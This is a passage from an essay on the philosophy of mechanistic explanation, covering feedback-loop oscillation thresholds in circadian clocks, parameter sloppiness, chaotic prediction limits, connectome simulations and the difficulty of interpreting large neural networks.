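If n is 10, the repressor must also block more than 80 percent of production for the loop to keep oscillating. With b and K both equal to 1, the repressor blocks that much when k is above about 5.7. A cell with k = 5 settles to constant concentrations after a small disturbance, while a cell with k = 7 keeps oscillating. A diagram of the loop's three molecules and arrows would be the same for both cells.

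The derivation also gives the period at the threshold, which is 2π/(√3 b), or about 3.6/b. A 24-hour rhythm would need b to be about 0.15 per hour, which gives each kind of molecule a half-life of about 4.6 hours. Unequal decay rates make oscillation harder. If one molecule decays four times as fast as the other two, n has to be above 12.5 instead of 8.

Goodwin himself wrongly concluded, after running his model on an analog computer, that it could keep oscillating with n equal to 2 or 3. J. S. Griffith corrected him in 1968. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report Griffith's limit as 9, though with equal decay rates the algebra gives 8. Biologists considered such a high value unrealistic, but later modellers found that the loop could oscillate with lower values if other steps, such as the breakdown of the molecules, were also nonlinear (not proportional to concentration). Goodwin misjudged the loop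 even though he had the equations, so someone who has only the diagram has little chance of judging it correctly.

In 1995 Albert Goldbeter adapted Goodwin's model to the fruit fly, with five equations for *per* messenger RNA and the forms of PER. The concentrations soon became constant with some values for the rates, but with others, which he argued were biologically plausible, they oscillated with a 24-hour period and returned to the same cycle after a disturbance. He could vary the period from 19.3 to 64 hours by changing the maximum rate at which PER breaks down, which suggested an explanation for Konopka's mutants with short and long days. The list of five stages does not explain their different periods, because those mutants go through the same stages as normal flies.

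Goldbeter's result still didn't show that the proposed loop was the real one. Bechtel and Abrahamsen note that PER turned out to lack the part it would need to bind to DNA, so it couldn't suppress its own gene directly. In mammals, which have a related clock, PER and another protein, CRY, together remove a complex that would otherwise activate the gene. Goldbeter's equations had produced the right rhythm even though the loop's central step was wrong. A thick description can show that a mechanism would produce a phenomenon if it existed, but biologists still have to find out whether it exists.

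The same question arises when many clocks work together. In mammals, thousands of neurons in a small region of the brain keep daily time. When David Welsh and colleagues separated such neurons in 1995, their periods ranged from 21.25 to 26.25 hours, yet the intact animal keeps a very regular rhythm. The neurons evidently influence one another, but that alone doesn't explain why they synchronise, because oscillators can influence one another without synchronising. Arthur Winfree showed this in 1967 for networks of oscillators with different natural frequencies. If the connections are weaker than a threshold, each oscillator keeps its own frequency. Above the threshold, synchronised clusters form, and if the connections are strong enough, the whole network synchronises.

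### Why cycles are a special difficulty

Bechtel (2011) generalises from such cases in *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*. Philosophers had described mechanisms as sequences of operations. They described these operations qualitatively, without rates, as in "the cell transcribes DNA into RNA". Bechtel argues that such accounts are insufficient for mechanisms organised in cycles, which living things depend on.

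His argument for the second claim starts from an organism's need to rebuild its own parts as they wear out. If one part repairs another, something must repair the repairer, and something else must repair that. A finite organism can avoid an endless series of repairers only if the series loops back, so that some part helps to rebuild the parts on which its own repair depends. Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century mechanical duck had more than a thousand moving parts and could flap its wings and appear to digest fish, but it had no such loop. Its makers powered it by setting weights, and nothing inside the duck could repair it.

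Biologists have sometimes discovered cycles because they couldn't complete a sequence. In 1920 Torsten Thunberg was trying to list the reactions by which cells break down food. His sequence ran from succinic acid through four intermediate compounds to acetic acid, but he couldn't extend it, because removing two more hydrogen atoms from acetic acid would not have produced any known compound. He proposed that two molecules of acetic acid join to make succinic acid, which turned the sequence into a cycle. Some of his details were wrong, and in 1937 Hans Krebs and William Johnson proposed a better cycle, now called the Krebs cycle.

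A diagram with a feedback loop still doesn't show that the mechanism will keep oscillating, because cycles and feedback, in Bechtel's words, "make possible, but do not guarantee, ongoing oscillatory activity". He criticises Machamer and colleagues for mentioning cycles but treating them as a minor variation on a sequence. In a cycle, a later operation can change how an earlier one works. When all the operations are changing at once, nobody can keep track of them by imagining one after another.

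Goodwin's equations show why rates matter more in a loop than in a one-way chain. If the repressor had no effect on the gene, s would be zero and every disturbance would die away for any positive b. The rates in such a chain determine only where the system settles and how long it takes. With feedback, they also determine whether it settles at all. So Bechtel is right to treat sequential thinking and qualitative thinking as related faults, though omitting rates is the more basic fault.

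Thinking in sequences can also affect what scientists notice. Cells extract energy from glucose by a series of reactions called glycolysis. In yeast extract, the concentration of one of its products rises and falls about once a minute, because later products speed up or slow down an enzyme that acts earlier. According to Bechtel, biologists usually list the reactions from glucose to alcohol or lactic acid and mention the feedback, but seldom recognise that it can cause oscillations. They often treat such variation as noise and average it out.

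Bechtel thinks biologists usually still need a sequential account first, and can only then see where the mechanism departs from it. A dynamic mechanistic explanation then adds a computational model, whose variables and terms correspond to parts and operations that biologists have identified in the laboratory. Goldbeter's equation for *per* messenger RNA, for example, has two terms. One is the rate at which the cell makes the RNA, which falls as PER builds up in the nucleus, and the other is the rate at which the RNA breaks down.

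Levy and Bechtel (2016), in *Towards Mechanism 2.0*, call for a broader philosophy of mechanisms. They argue that philosophers had relied on a narrow set of examples, mostly from cell and molecular biology and neuroscience, while scientists count many other explanations as mechanistic. The criticism is fair, because an account based on protein synthesis will naturally make mechanisms look like production lines.

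Fang (2021), in *Toward Mechanism 2.1*, goes further and changes the definition of a mechanism. Fang defines it as a dynamic causal system whose components interact, typically nonlinearly, to produce a phenomenon. The general form is

dx/dt = F(x, u, p)

where x stands for the states of the components, u for inputs from outside and p for the parameters that give the form and strength of each causal connection.

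Fang's main example is a model by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues of how five areas of the brain respond to written words. Its equation is

dx/dt = (A + Σ uⱼBʲ)x + Cu

The matrix A contains the strengths of the connections between areas when there is no input. Each matrix Bʲ gives the changes that input j makes to those connections, and C gives the direct effects of inputs on areas. A word on a screen acts directly on the first visual area, while attention strengthens or weakens connections between areas. An ordinary diagram could use an arrow for both, but in the equation the word's effect appears in C and attention's effect appears in one of the Bʲ matrices.

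This example illustrates well what equations add, but it is less general than the definition. If the inputs stay constant, the equation is linear in x. A linear system can settle, grow without limit or oscillate with an amplitude that depends on where it started. It can't return to one particular rhythm after a disturbance, as a fly's clock does. The clock needs a nonlinear rule, such as Goodwin's f(Z).

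Building the dynamics into the definition of a mechanism also seems unnecessary, since only descriptions can lack a transition rule. Fang allows that diagrams and verbal descriptions can explain when the question isn't about dynamics.

### Equations without parts

An equation, like a list of stages, can leave out what we need for an explanation. The standard example is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, which describes what happens when people wag both index fingers in rhythm. *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (Zednik, 2011) presents the model and the dispute about it.

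At low speeds people can keep up either of two patterns. In one, both fingers point inwards together and then outwards together. In the other, they move in parallel, like windscreen wipers. At high speeds only the first pattern is stable, and anyone who starts with the second switches to the first.

The model has one state variable, φ, the difference in phase between the fingers. It is 0 for the inward-and-outward pattern and 180 degrees (π radians) for the parallel one. The rule is

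dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive constants, unrelated to those used earlier, and b/a falls as the fingers move faster. Let ε be a small departure from one of the patterns. Near φ = 0, the rule becomes dε/dt = −(a + 4b)ε, so the departure always shrinks. Near φ = π, it becomes dε/dt = (a − 4b)ε, so the departure shrinks only if b/a is greater than 0.25. When the fingers move fast enough for b/a to fall below 0.25, the parallel pattern becomes unstable.

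The model correctly predicts the switch. It also predicts that slowing down again won't bring the parallel pattern back, because the inward-and-outward pattern is stable at every speed. The model has a transition rule, so by that test it is a thick description. But φ, a and b describe only the movement of the fingers, and the model contains no muscles, nerves or brain areas.

David Kaplan and Carl Craver (2011) argue that it therefore doesn't explain the coordination. They propose a mapping requirement for explanatory models in neuroscience. The variables in the model must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the mathematical relations between the variables to causal relations between the components. The correspondence can be partial, but a model with none only describes the phenomenon, however accurately.

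Defenders of the finger model reply that it does more than describe, because it predicts what would happen if someone changed the speed or pushed a finger out of rhythm. Zednik thinks this misses the point, which is that the model doesn't explain why its equation applies to fingers or under what conditions it would stop applying. Other researchers have used versions of the model for animals' gaits, speech and coordination between two people. This generality is an achievement, but it also means that the equation can be true of systems that work differently, so it can't identify the mechanism in any of them. A list of stages has a different limitation, since it can be true of systems that behave differently.

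Goldbeter's model meets the mapping requirement much better, since it includes the concentrations of identified molecules and the rates of known operations. The mapping is still imperfect, because the suppression term represents a direct action of PER that doesn't occur. The governor's equations meet the requirement almost completely.

Zednik, writing shortly before Kaplan and Craver's paper appeared, accepts much of the worry about the finger model but denies that it applies to dynamical models in general. He thinks we have to look at how scientists interpret an equation, because the same mathematics can express a law or describe a mechanism.

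One of Zednik's examples is a model by Esther Thelen and colleagues of a mistake infants make. After reaching several times for a toy in one place, they keep reaching there even when they have just seen someone hide it in another. In the model, the tendency to reach towards each place depends on three inputs: the unchanging layout of the task, the cue about where the toy is now, and the memory of earlier reaches. Zednik counts these as operations of a mechanism. But Thelen and colleagues could only speculate about where in the brain they occur, so at best the model is a mechanism sketch with equations.

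His other example is stronger. Randall Beer used simulated evolution to produce an agent with a 14-neuron network that moves from side to side to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent scans back and forth under the object before settling on a position, a behaviour that Beer hadn't designed and couldn't read off the agent's 16 equations. To explain it, Beer divided the system into two interacting parts, the agent's brain and body and its surroundings. He then worked out, for each position of the object, which way the agent would end up moving if the object stayed there.

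The agent reverses when it enters a region that drives it the opposite way and stays there long enough for its velocity to change. If it passes through too quickly, it overshoots. The scanning is a particular series of overshoots and reversals, so it depends on how fast the network responds compared with how fast the agent moves. Beer's explanation has parts, operations and a rule for how they change over time, even though the two parts act on each other continuously. It is a convincing counterexample to the claim that dynamical models only describe, although Beer, unlike biologists, had the system's complete equations from the start.

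Issad and Malaterre raise a further doubt in the title of a 2015 paper, *Are Dynamic Mechanistic Explanations Still Mechanistic?* If we explain a rhythm by deriving it from equations, the derivation may be what explains it, rather than the parts. The derivation of the threshold of 8 does not depend on genes or proteins, and would hold for any three quantities that affected one another in the same way and decayed at the same rate. This looks like the older view that scientists explain an event by deriving it from a law.

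Bechtel gives three reasons to think it is different. The equations describe the operations of particular parts and aren't general laws. Modellers use them to test whether a proposed mechanism would produce a phenomenon they already know occurs. And biologists must be able to find the parts by other means, such as removing or stimulating them. The first two are not decisive, since an astronomer could also use Newton's laws to test whether a proposed planet would produce a known irregularity in another planet's orbit. The third is better, and the history of the fly's clock supports it. Goldbeter's explanation of the fly needed repair when biologists learned that PER can't bind to DNA, even though the mathematics of the loop was still correct.

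## Why a full description of the dynamics is often impractical

Goldbeter's model of the fly's clock settles into a steady state with some rates and oscillates with others, so predicting what the clock will do requires knowing its actual rates. Four obstacles often make a full thick description impractical. Researchers may be unable to measure the rates. Many different sets of rates may fit the data equally well. A tiny error in the starting state may grow until the prediction is useless. And a complete and exact description may be too large for anyone to understand.

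### Measuring rates in a worm

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had much of its wiring diagram since 1986. The version in *Brain functions emerge as thermal equilibrium states of the connectome* (2024) contains 12,071 connections among 280 of the neurons. But Haspel, Baker and colleagues wrote in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023) that nobody could yet simulate the whole nervous system of this or any other animal. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or how quickly one affects another. Without that information, biologists can't work out the dynamics of even two connected neurons.

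Haspel and colleagues want to find a function for each neuron that gives its output from its inputs and internal state, as engineers have for each transistor on a chip. Biologists have to stimulate the inputs as well as record the neurons, because two neurons may become active together when a third drives both. They have to stimulate the inputs separately and in combination, and a neuron with 20 inputs, each either on or off, has over a million combinations. The task may be feasible in the worm, because each neuron has a counterpart in other worms, so researchers can pool results from many animals. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and researchers can't yet record all the inputs to even one of them.

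Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did much of the single-neuron part of this work. They stimulated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, or about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram, using genes to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit, and making common assumptions about timing. The simulation matched the measurements less well than guessing the average response for every pair. It improved when they fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to their measurements, but the agreement was still poor.

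One reason the wiring diagram doesn't fully predict a worm's neural responses is that neurons also release molecules that drift to neurons they aren't connected to. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the diagram predicted the responses somewhat better. Researchers can also misjudge whether a connection excites or inhibits. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases others.

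Wiring alone can still explain a good deal. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a simulation of an adult fly's nervous system in a simulated body, with nothing fitted to the fly's behaviour. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources. With the wiring shuffled but each neuron's number of connections and their signs preserved, it reached only 18 percent. So the particular wiring matters a great deal for finding an odour, even with rates that are probably wrong. In separate tests of 15 known pathways, the failures came from leaving out an electrical connection and the neurons' ongoing activity, neither of which is in the wiring diagram.

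### Different numbers, same behaviour

Even good data on what a system does may not be enough to determine its rates. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part pattern that a small circuit produces in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Their model has three neurons and seven synapses. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations of five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse.

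About 20 percent of the circuits (4,047,375) fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which required 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, to fall within the ranges recorded from 99 lobsters. About 2.2 percent of all the circuits (452,516) passed. These included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the strongest value tested. A biologist who had only a recording of the rhythm could therefore infer very little about the strength of most of the synapses.

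The numbers still matter, since almost 98 percent of the combinations failed the stricter test, and one synapse had to be weak in nearly all the circuits that passed. But the rhythm depends mostly on how the synaptic strengths and the neurons' properties combine. Circuits with identical synapses could produce very different rhythms if their neurons differed, so a wiring diagram with every strength filled in would still not be enough to predict the rhythm.

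Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, found a similar pattern in other parts of biology. They started from a 48-parameter model of how cells respond to growth factors, fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments. Even after fitting, the 95 percent confidence interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model made usefully precise predictions about new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

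This is possible because the model's behaviour depends strongly on some combinations of parameters and hardly at all on others. Gutenkunst and colleagues call such models sloppy, and found that all 17 models they examined, including several of circadian clocks, were sloppy. If we shift the parameters by a small amount u in some direction, the behaviour changes by about λu², where λ measures how sensitive the model is in that direction. The shift needed to produce a given change is therefore proportional to 1/√λ. In 16 of the 17 models, λ varied by a factor of more than a million between directions, so the parameters could move over 1,000 times further in the least sensitive direction than in the most sensitive one for the same effect.

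More data may not help much. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that many parameters in most of the models would still be uncertain by more than 100 percent with 100 times as many data points as parameters and each data point accurate to 10 percent. The parameters could instead be measured directly, but the measurements would have to be very precise and cover every parameter, since one bad value can spoil the predictions if the behaviour is sensitive to it.

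Gutenkunst and colleagues advise modellers to concentrate on predictions instead of parameters. This is sensible as long as the predictions concern conditions similar to those in the data. The seedling cabinet shows what can go wrong otherwise. Let P be the heater's power, h the rate at which heat leaks out for each degree above room temperature, and m the heat needed to warm the cabinet by one degree. With the heater on,

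dC/dt = (P − h(C − R))/m

This is the earlier equation if P/h = 30 and h/m = 0.1. If we double P, h and m together, the temperature behaves exactly as before, so we cannot tell from any temperature record of the cabinet which set of values is right. Now suppose we add a tray of soil whose heat capacity equals the smaller value of m. The two sets of values then give different predictions, because the rate constant falls from 0.1 to 0.05 per minute with the smaller values but only to 0.067 with the larger ones.

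We could use the soil to find out which set is right, but White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) warn in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that details the model omits can start to matter in experiments chosen to pin down its parameters. The model may then fit the new data badly whatever its parameters are.

### Exact rules and growing errors

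Suppose we know the rule exactly and it has no unknown parameters. We may still be unable to predict very far ahead. A standard example is the rule

x_next = 4x(1 − x)

where x is between 0 and 1. To see what happens to an error, write x as sin²(πθ). Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ)

Each step doubles θ, so it also doubles any error in θ. The error in x can grow or shrink at a particular step, but on average it doubles too. If we know the starting value to within 10⁻¹⁰, the error after 33 steps is about 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.86, which is most of the range. A starting value a thousand times more precise gives us only ten more steps, and to predict 100 steps ahead we would need about 30 decimal places. Computers round numbers, and the rounding errors grow in the same way. If a computer keeps 16 decimal digits, its results after about 50 steps are unrelated to the true sequence.

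Many thick descriptions don't have this problem. When the cabinet cools with its heater off, an error of 1 degree in the starting temperature shrinks to 0.37 degrees in ten minutes. Goldbeter's clock returns to the same cycle after a disturbance, although its timing within the cycle may shift. We have to examine the rule to know whether errors grow.

### A complete description nobody can follow

If we have a neural network's weights, we largely avoid the problems of measuring rates and fitting them to data. Companies keep many models' weights private, but their own staff can read them. However, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers agree little on which concepts to use to interpret what they measure.

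A full description is often impractical partly because it would include so many operations. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, and each weight takes roughly one multiplication and one addition. A dense model with 7 billion weights therefore performs about 14 billion operations per token, or 14 trillion for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Reading one operation per second without a break, one person would take about 444,000 years. A million people sharing the work equally would take a little over five months, and they still wouldn't know why the model gave its answer.

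A system can be large and still have an account that people understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know exactly how it works. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Its arithmetic circuits are made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that gave the state of every transistor, and asked whether standard analyses would lead them to this account.

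They first removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because they perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need while starting up and another doesn't. A researcher who had only the removal results might wrongly conclude that these transistors are specialized for a particular game, such as Donkey Kong.

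Other methods gave similar results. Some transistors switched on at rates closely related to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were side effects of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but these matches didn't show how the chip processes information.

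Jonas and Kording admit that starting a whole game is a poor choice of task, and that they might have learned more by removing transistors while the chip repeated a single arithmetic operation. Their experiment still shows that complete data and a well-known method are not enough to understand the chip. Engineers already understand it, so the experiment doesn't show that the chip is too complex to understand.

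A trained network is harder to describe because nobody designed its modules, and a short account of it may not exist. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that we understand a system only if we can describe it compactly. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, so we should expect a network that plays it well to be complicated. Much of what a network learns about the world is also a collection of separate facts, which no summary can shorten. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks that classify everyday photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed networks were not understandable.

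Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how a network learns, because fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. This is good advice for finding out how the network came to recognise cats, but not how the finished network recognises one. Even if a whole network is hard to compress, some of its abilities may be easier to describe than others. For example, a network may store millions of unrelated facts but use a fairly simple procedure to look them up.

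Ratti and López Rubio argue for a stronger conclusion in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*: a mechanistic model explains less as it gains components, because it becomes less intelligible. This follows only if people must be able to understand an explanation, which is part of the dispute over whether leaving out details is a fault.

### Searching for a smaller circuit

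One way to deal with a network's size is to look for a small circuit that performs the task by itself. We could then study a few dozen neurons and ignore the rest. But even a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, so we can't test them all.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer search could avoid this. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of a transformer. One version of the problem is to find a circuit, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. They proved that this is NP-hard, so unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, such as its square or cube.

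The problem stays hard in shallow networks, and even when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, which helps explain why a circuit can match the network on a set of test inputs and then fail on others. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) had already proved a similar result for abstract models of biological networks.

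Circuits that meet some weaker requirements are easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it reproduces the output and we know at least one neuron in it whose removal would change the output. We can find one by starting with the whole network and deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the change is quasi-minimal, and the search takes at most one run per neuron. But the circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful. They think a popular automated method, which deletes components whose removal makes little difference, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, not the smallest ones.

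Fast methods are therefore compatible with the proofs. For example, the running time of the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) grows roughly as the square of the number of places it examines in the model. A method like this can find useful circuits without guaranteeing the smallest one in every case. The proofs also concern the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this, but think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

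### Predicting a system only by running it

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if we can't predict its outcome any faster than by going through its steps. If large neural networks are like this, studying their internals may never let us predict their exact outputs with less computation than it takes to run them.

Some computations do resist shortcuts. Computer scientists have proved, for example, that there are problems a program can solve in about n³ steps, for an input of length n, but that no program can solve in n² steps. It is much harder to prove that a particular system has no shortcut, and our failure to find one is weak evidence. The rule x_next = 4x(1 − x) produces a sequence that looks random, but since each step doubles θ, the value after n steps is simply

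sin²(2ⁿπθ)

We can calculate the millionth value directly if we know θ precisely enough, so sensitivity to errors is different from irreducibility. A program that uses only whole numbers has no rounding errors, but it can still be irreducible, with no shortcut to its result.

A computer can perform 14 billion operations in a fraction of a second, so running a language model is usually practical. But people also want to know what the model will do with prompts they haven't tried, and why it gave a particular answer. Even if irreducibility ruled out a faster way to get the exact answer to every prompt, we could still learn general facts about the answers. For example, we can know without doing every sum that a calculator with a ten-digit display will never show more than ten digits.

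Coarse regularities can also hold when detailed prediction fails. In the rule above, repeated doubling spreads the fractional part of θ evenly between 0 and 1 from almost any starting point. Since x is below 0.25 whenever θ is within 1/6 of a whole number, we can be confident that x spends a third of its time below 0.25, even if we can't predict its value at step 50.

The usual example of such a regularity is a gas, whose pressure and temperature we can relate without tracking each molecule. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this example applies to brains. The molecules of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime of experience.

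But a coarse rule doesn't require interchangeable parts. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a linear network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. If we leave out the random noise that drives this network, we can write its rule as x_next = UVᵀx, where U and V are tables of numbers with 5,000 rows and six columns. The six numbers z = Vᵀx then have their own rule:

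z_next = (VᵀU)z

This rule contains 36 numbers, while the full table of connections contains 25 million. It exactly meets the earlier condition for a coarse rule, even though the units can all be different. But most networks are not linear, and for them a rule like this will usually be approximate, if it exists at all.

How much detail we can drop also depends on the question. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in a fly larva, the number and strength of each neuron's connections govern the overall size of the brain's response, while the exact wiring governs where inputs go. A coarse model could therefore predict how strongly the larva's brain responds to an input, but not which neurons the input reaches.

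## Whether leaving out the dynamics makes an explanation worse

Even if we could measure every rate in a system and follow every equation, we might not want to include them all in an explanation. Philosophers disagree about whether leaving them out makes the explanation worse. We can test each position by asking which gene is involved in the fruit fly's clock and why the clock's period is about 24 hours.

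A list of stages is enough to answer the first question, because it names *per*. Biologists could give this answer long before they knew any rates. Bechtel recounts in *Explaining Features of Fine-Grained Phenomena Using Abstract Analyses of Phenomena and Mechanisms* that after Konopka found the gene, biologists could not study what it does until cloning became available in the 1980s.

No list of this kind could contain the answer to the second question. If we multiply every rate in Goodwin's equations by four, each concentration passes through the same values in the same order, but four times as fast, so a 24-hour clock becomes a 6-hour clock. The stages, their order and the connections between the molecules stay the same.

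### More detail, or more relevant detail

Critics often say mechanists believe that adding detail always improves an explanation. According to Hochstein, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta calls this view "the More Detail the Better" and finds it in Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement. Craver encouraged this reading when he called Hodgkin and Huxley's model a sketch partly because it didn't specify how the membrane's channels open and close.

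If the view were right, we could improve the answer "*per*" by adding the weight of the PER protein. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) gives a more extreme case. Suppose we want to explain why a neuron releases neurotransmitter when it receives some at its inputs. A model that tracked every atom in the neuron would describe organised parts that change according to causal principles, so it would meet the basic mechanist conditions. But it would be a poor explanation compared with the textbook account of channels and ions.

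Coarse explanations can be poor too. Franklin-Hall also describes a model that divides the neuron into four chunks. Neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases neurotransmitter. Every step is true and causal, but we learn almost nothing from the model. She argues that mechanists have not yet said precisely what rules out such models.

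According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Elliott Sober thinks we can always add low-level detail without harming an explanation, and that the worst we can say of the result is that it explains too much. But an explanation should also show which factors matter. If someone explains the fly's 24-hour period by listing ten thousand facts about the fly, including its eye colour, we still don't know which of them the period depends on.

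Craver and Kaplan replied to the critics in 2020 that only relevant details count, and that relevance depends on a contrast. We ask why something is one way rather than another, and a complete explanation includes whatever makes the difference. Craver had made a similar point in 2007, writing that a good explanation describes "all and only" the relevant features of a mechanism (quoted in Baumgartner and Casini 2025, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*). Siegel and Craver (2023) add in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that the mapping requirement only separates models that reveal something about a mechanism from those that merely redescribe its behaviour, and doesn't rank models by how much they reveal.

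*How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, by Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, describes a procedure that Krickel had developed with Matej Kohár for finding the details relevant to an explanation. For example, we might want to explain why a neuron's voltage peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher.

1. Find the mechanism that produces the actual peak.
2. Find the mechanisms that would produce higher peaks.
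3. Pick the one among these that is most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between these two mechanisms, and keep only those that separate the actual mechanism from every mechanism that would produce a higher peak.

The differences that remain at the end of the procedure are the explanation. Krickel and colleagues present the procedure as an ideal because nobody could examine every possible mechanism.

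We can apply the procedure to the clock by asking why the period is 24 hours rather than shorter. In Goodwin's loop near the threshold for oscillation, speeding up the decay of any one of the three molecules shortens the period, so no single decay rate separates the actual clock from every faster one. The faster loops are alike in that a disturbance travels around them sooner. This answer is abstract, since it doesn't mention any particular molecule, but it is still about the dynamics. For the question about the gene, the procedure gives *per* and no rates.

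So the correction answers the charge that mechanists want detail for its own sake, and it gives the right result on both questions. It also allows an explanation to be complete without naming any particular part or connection. Krickel and colleagues illustrate this with a 2017 study of Alzheimer's disease by Yu and colleagues, who divided the brain into 90 regions and measured how closely each region's activity was synchronized with that of the others in five frequency bands. In patients, the regions that are normally best connected, called hubs, had lost more of their connectivity than other regions. Patients whose hubs had lost more also tended to score worse on cognitive tests.

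Greater damage to their hubs explains why some patients have cognitive deficits and others don't. A list of every connection in every patient's brain would not improve this explanation, because the exact connections differ between patients with the same deficits. Krickel and colleagues acknowledge that the study's evidence is correlational, so damage to hubs may not be the cause. They also describe a hypothesis that hubs take on extra load as other regions fail, until the hubs become overloaded and the network deteriorates abruptly. To explain why the decline is abrupt rather than gradual, we would need to know how load moves between regions and how much load a hub can take.

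Once we have chosen a contrast, we still need to know whether we have included enough. In *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, Baetu proposes testing this by simulation. If a mathematical model of the known parts reproduces the phenomenon, this is evidence that the parts are sufficient. The test can expose a missing part that would be easy to miss in a diagram. But passing it doesn't show that the parts are the right ones, as we saw with Goldbeter's model.

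### Explaining by the pattern of connections

Some explanations leave out most facts about a system's parts and keep only how the parts are connected. Bechtel and Arnon Levy defended such explanations in 2013, using the biologist Uri Alon's work on motifs, which are small patterns of connection that recur in the networks of genes and proteins in cells. An analysis of a motif assumes very little about the parts, so it can apply to many different systems.

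Bechtel applies the idea to the circadian clock in mammals. By 2005 biologists had found so many interacting genes and proteins that models of the clock needed dozens or even hundreds of equations. These models produced a steady rhythm, but some researchers felt they still didn't understand why.

Hiroki Ueda and colleagues simplified the problem by concentrating on three stretches of DNA that switch clock genes on and off. In the brain's main clock, the first is most active during the day, the second in the evening and the third at night. They ignored the genes and proteins that carry influence from one stretch to another, and recorded only whether each stretch promotes or suppresses the others. The resulting network consists of two motifs: a delayed negative feedback loop, like Goodwin's, and a repressilator, a ring of three elements, each suppressing the next.

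Other scientists had already shown that both motifs can oscillate. In 2000 Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler modelled a repressilator and then built one from genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, where it oscillated with a period of several hours. Bechtel concludes that the motifs explain why the mammalian clock keeps oscillating. In his view, any system with such a motif will behave the same way if it meets some minimal conditions.

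The conditions matter more than this suggests. In the simplest model of a repressilator, the amount of each protein has its own equation:

dX₁/dt = f(X₃) − bX₁,  dX₂/dt = f(X₁) − bX₂,  dX₃/dt = f(X₂) − bX₃

Here f is the same decreasing function as in Goodwin's model, and b is again the decay rate. At the steady state all three amounts are equal. If s is the steepness of f there, small disturbances change as e^(λt) with

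(λ + b)³ = −s³

The largest real part of λ is s/2 − b, so the ring oscillates only if s > 2b. As before, n is the Hill exponent and R is the fraction of production that suppression blocks. Since f(X) = bX at the steady state, s = nRb, and the condition becomes

nR > 2

If n is 2, the ring always settles, because R is less than 1. If n is 3, it oscillates only if suppression blocks more than two-thirds of production. Goodwin's loop needed nR to be above 8, but the ring needs it to be above only 2, because it has three suppressing steps and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. So the motif explains why the clock can oscillate without one very steep step, but whether a particular clock does oscillate depends on its values of n and R.

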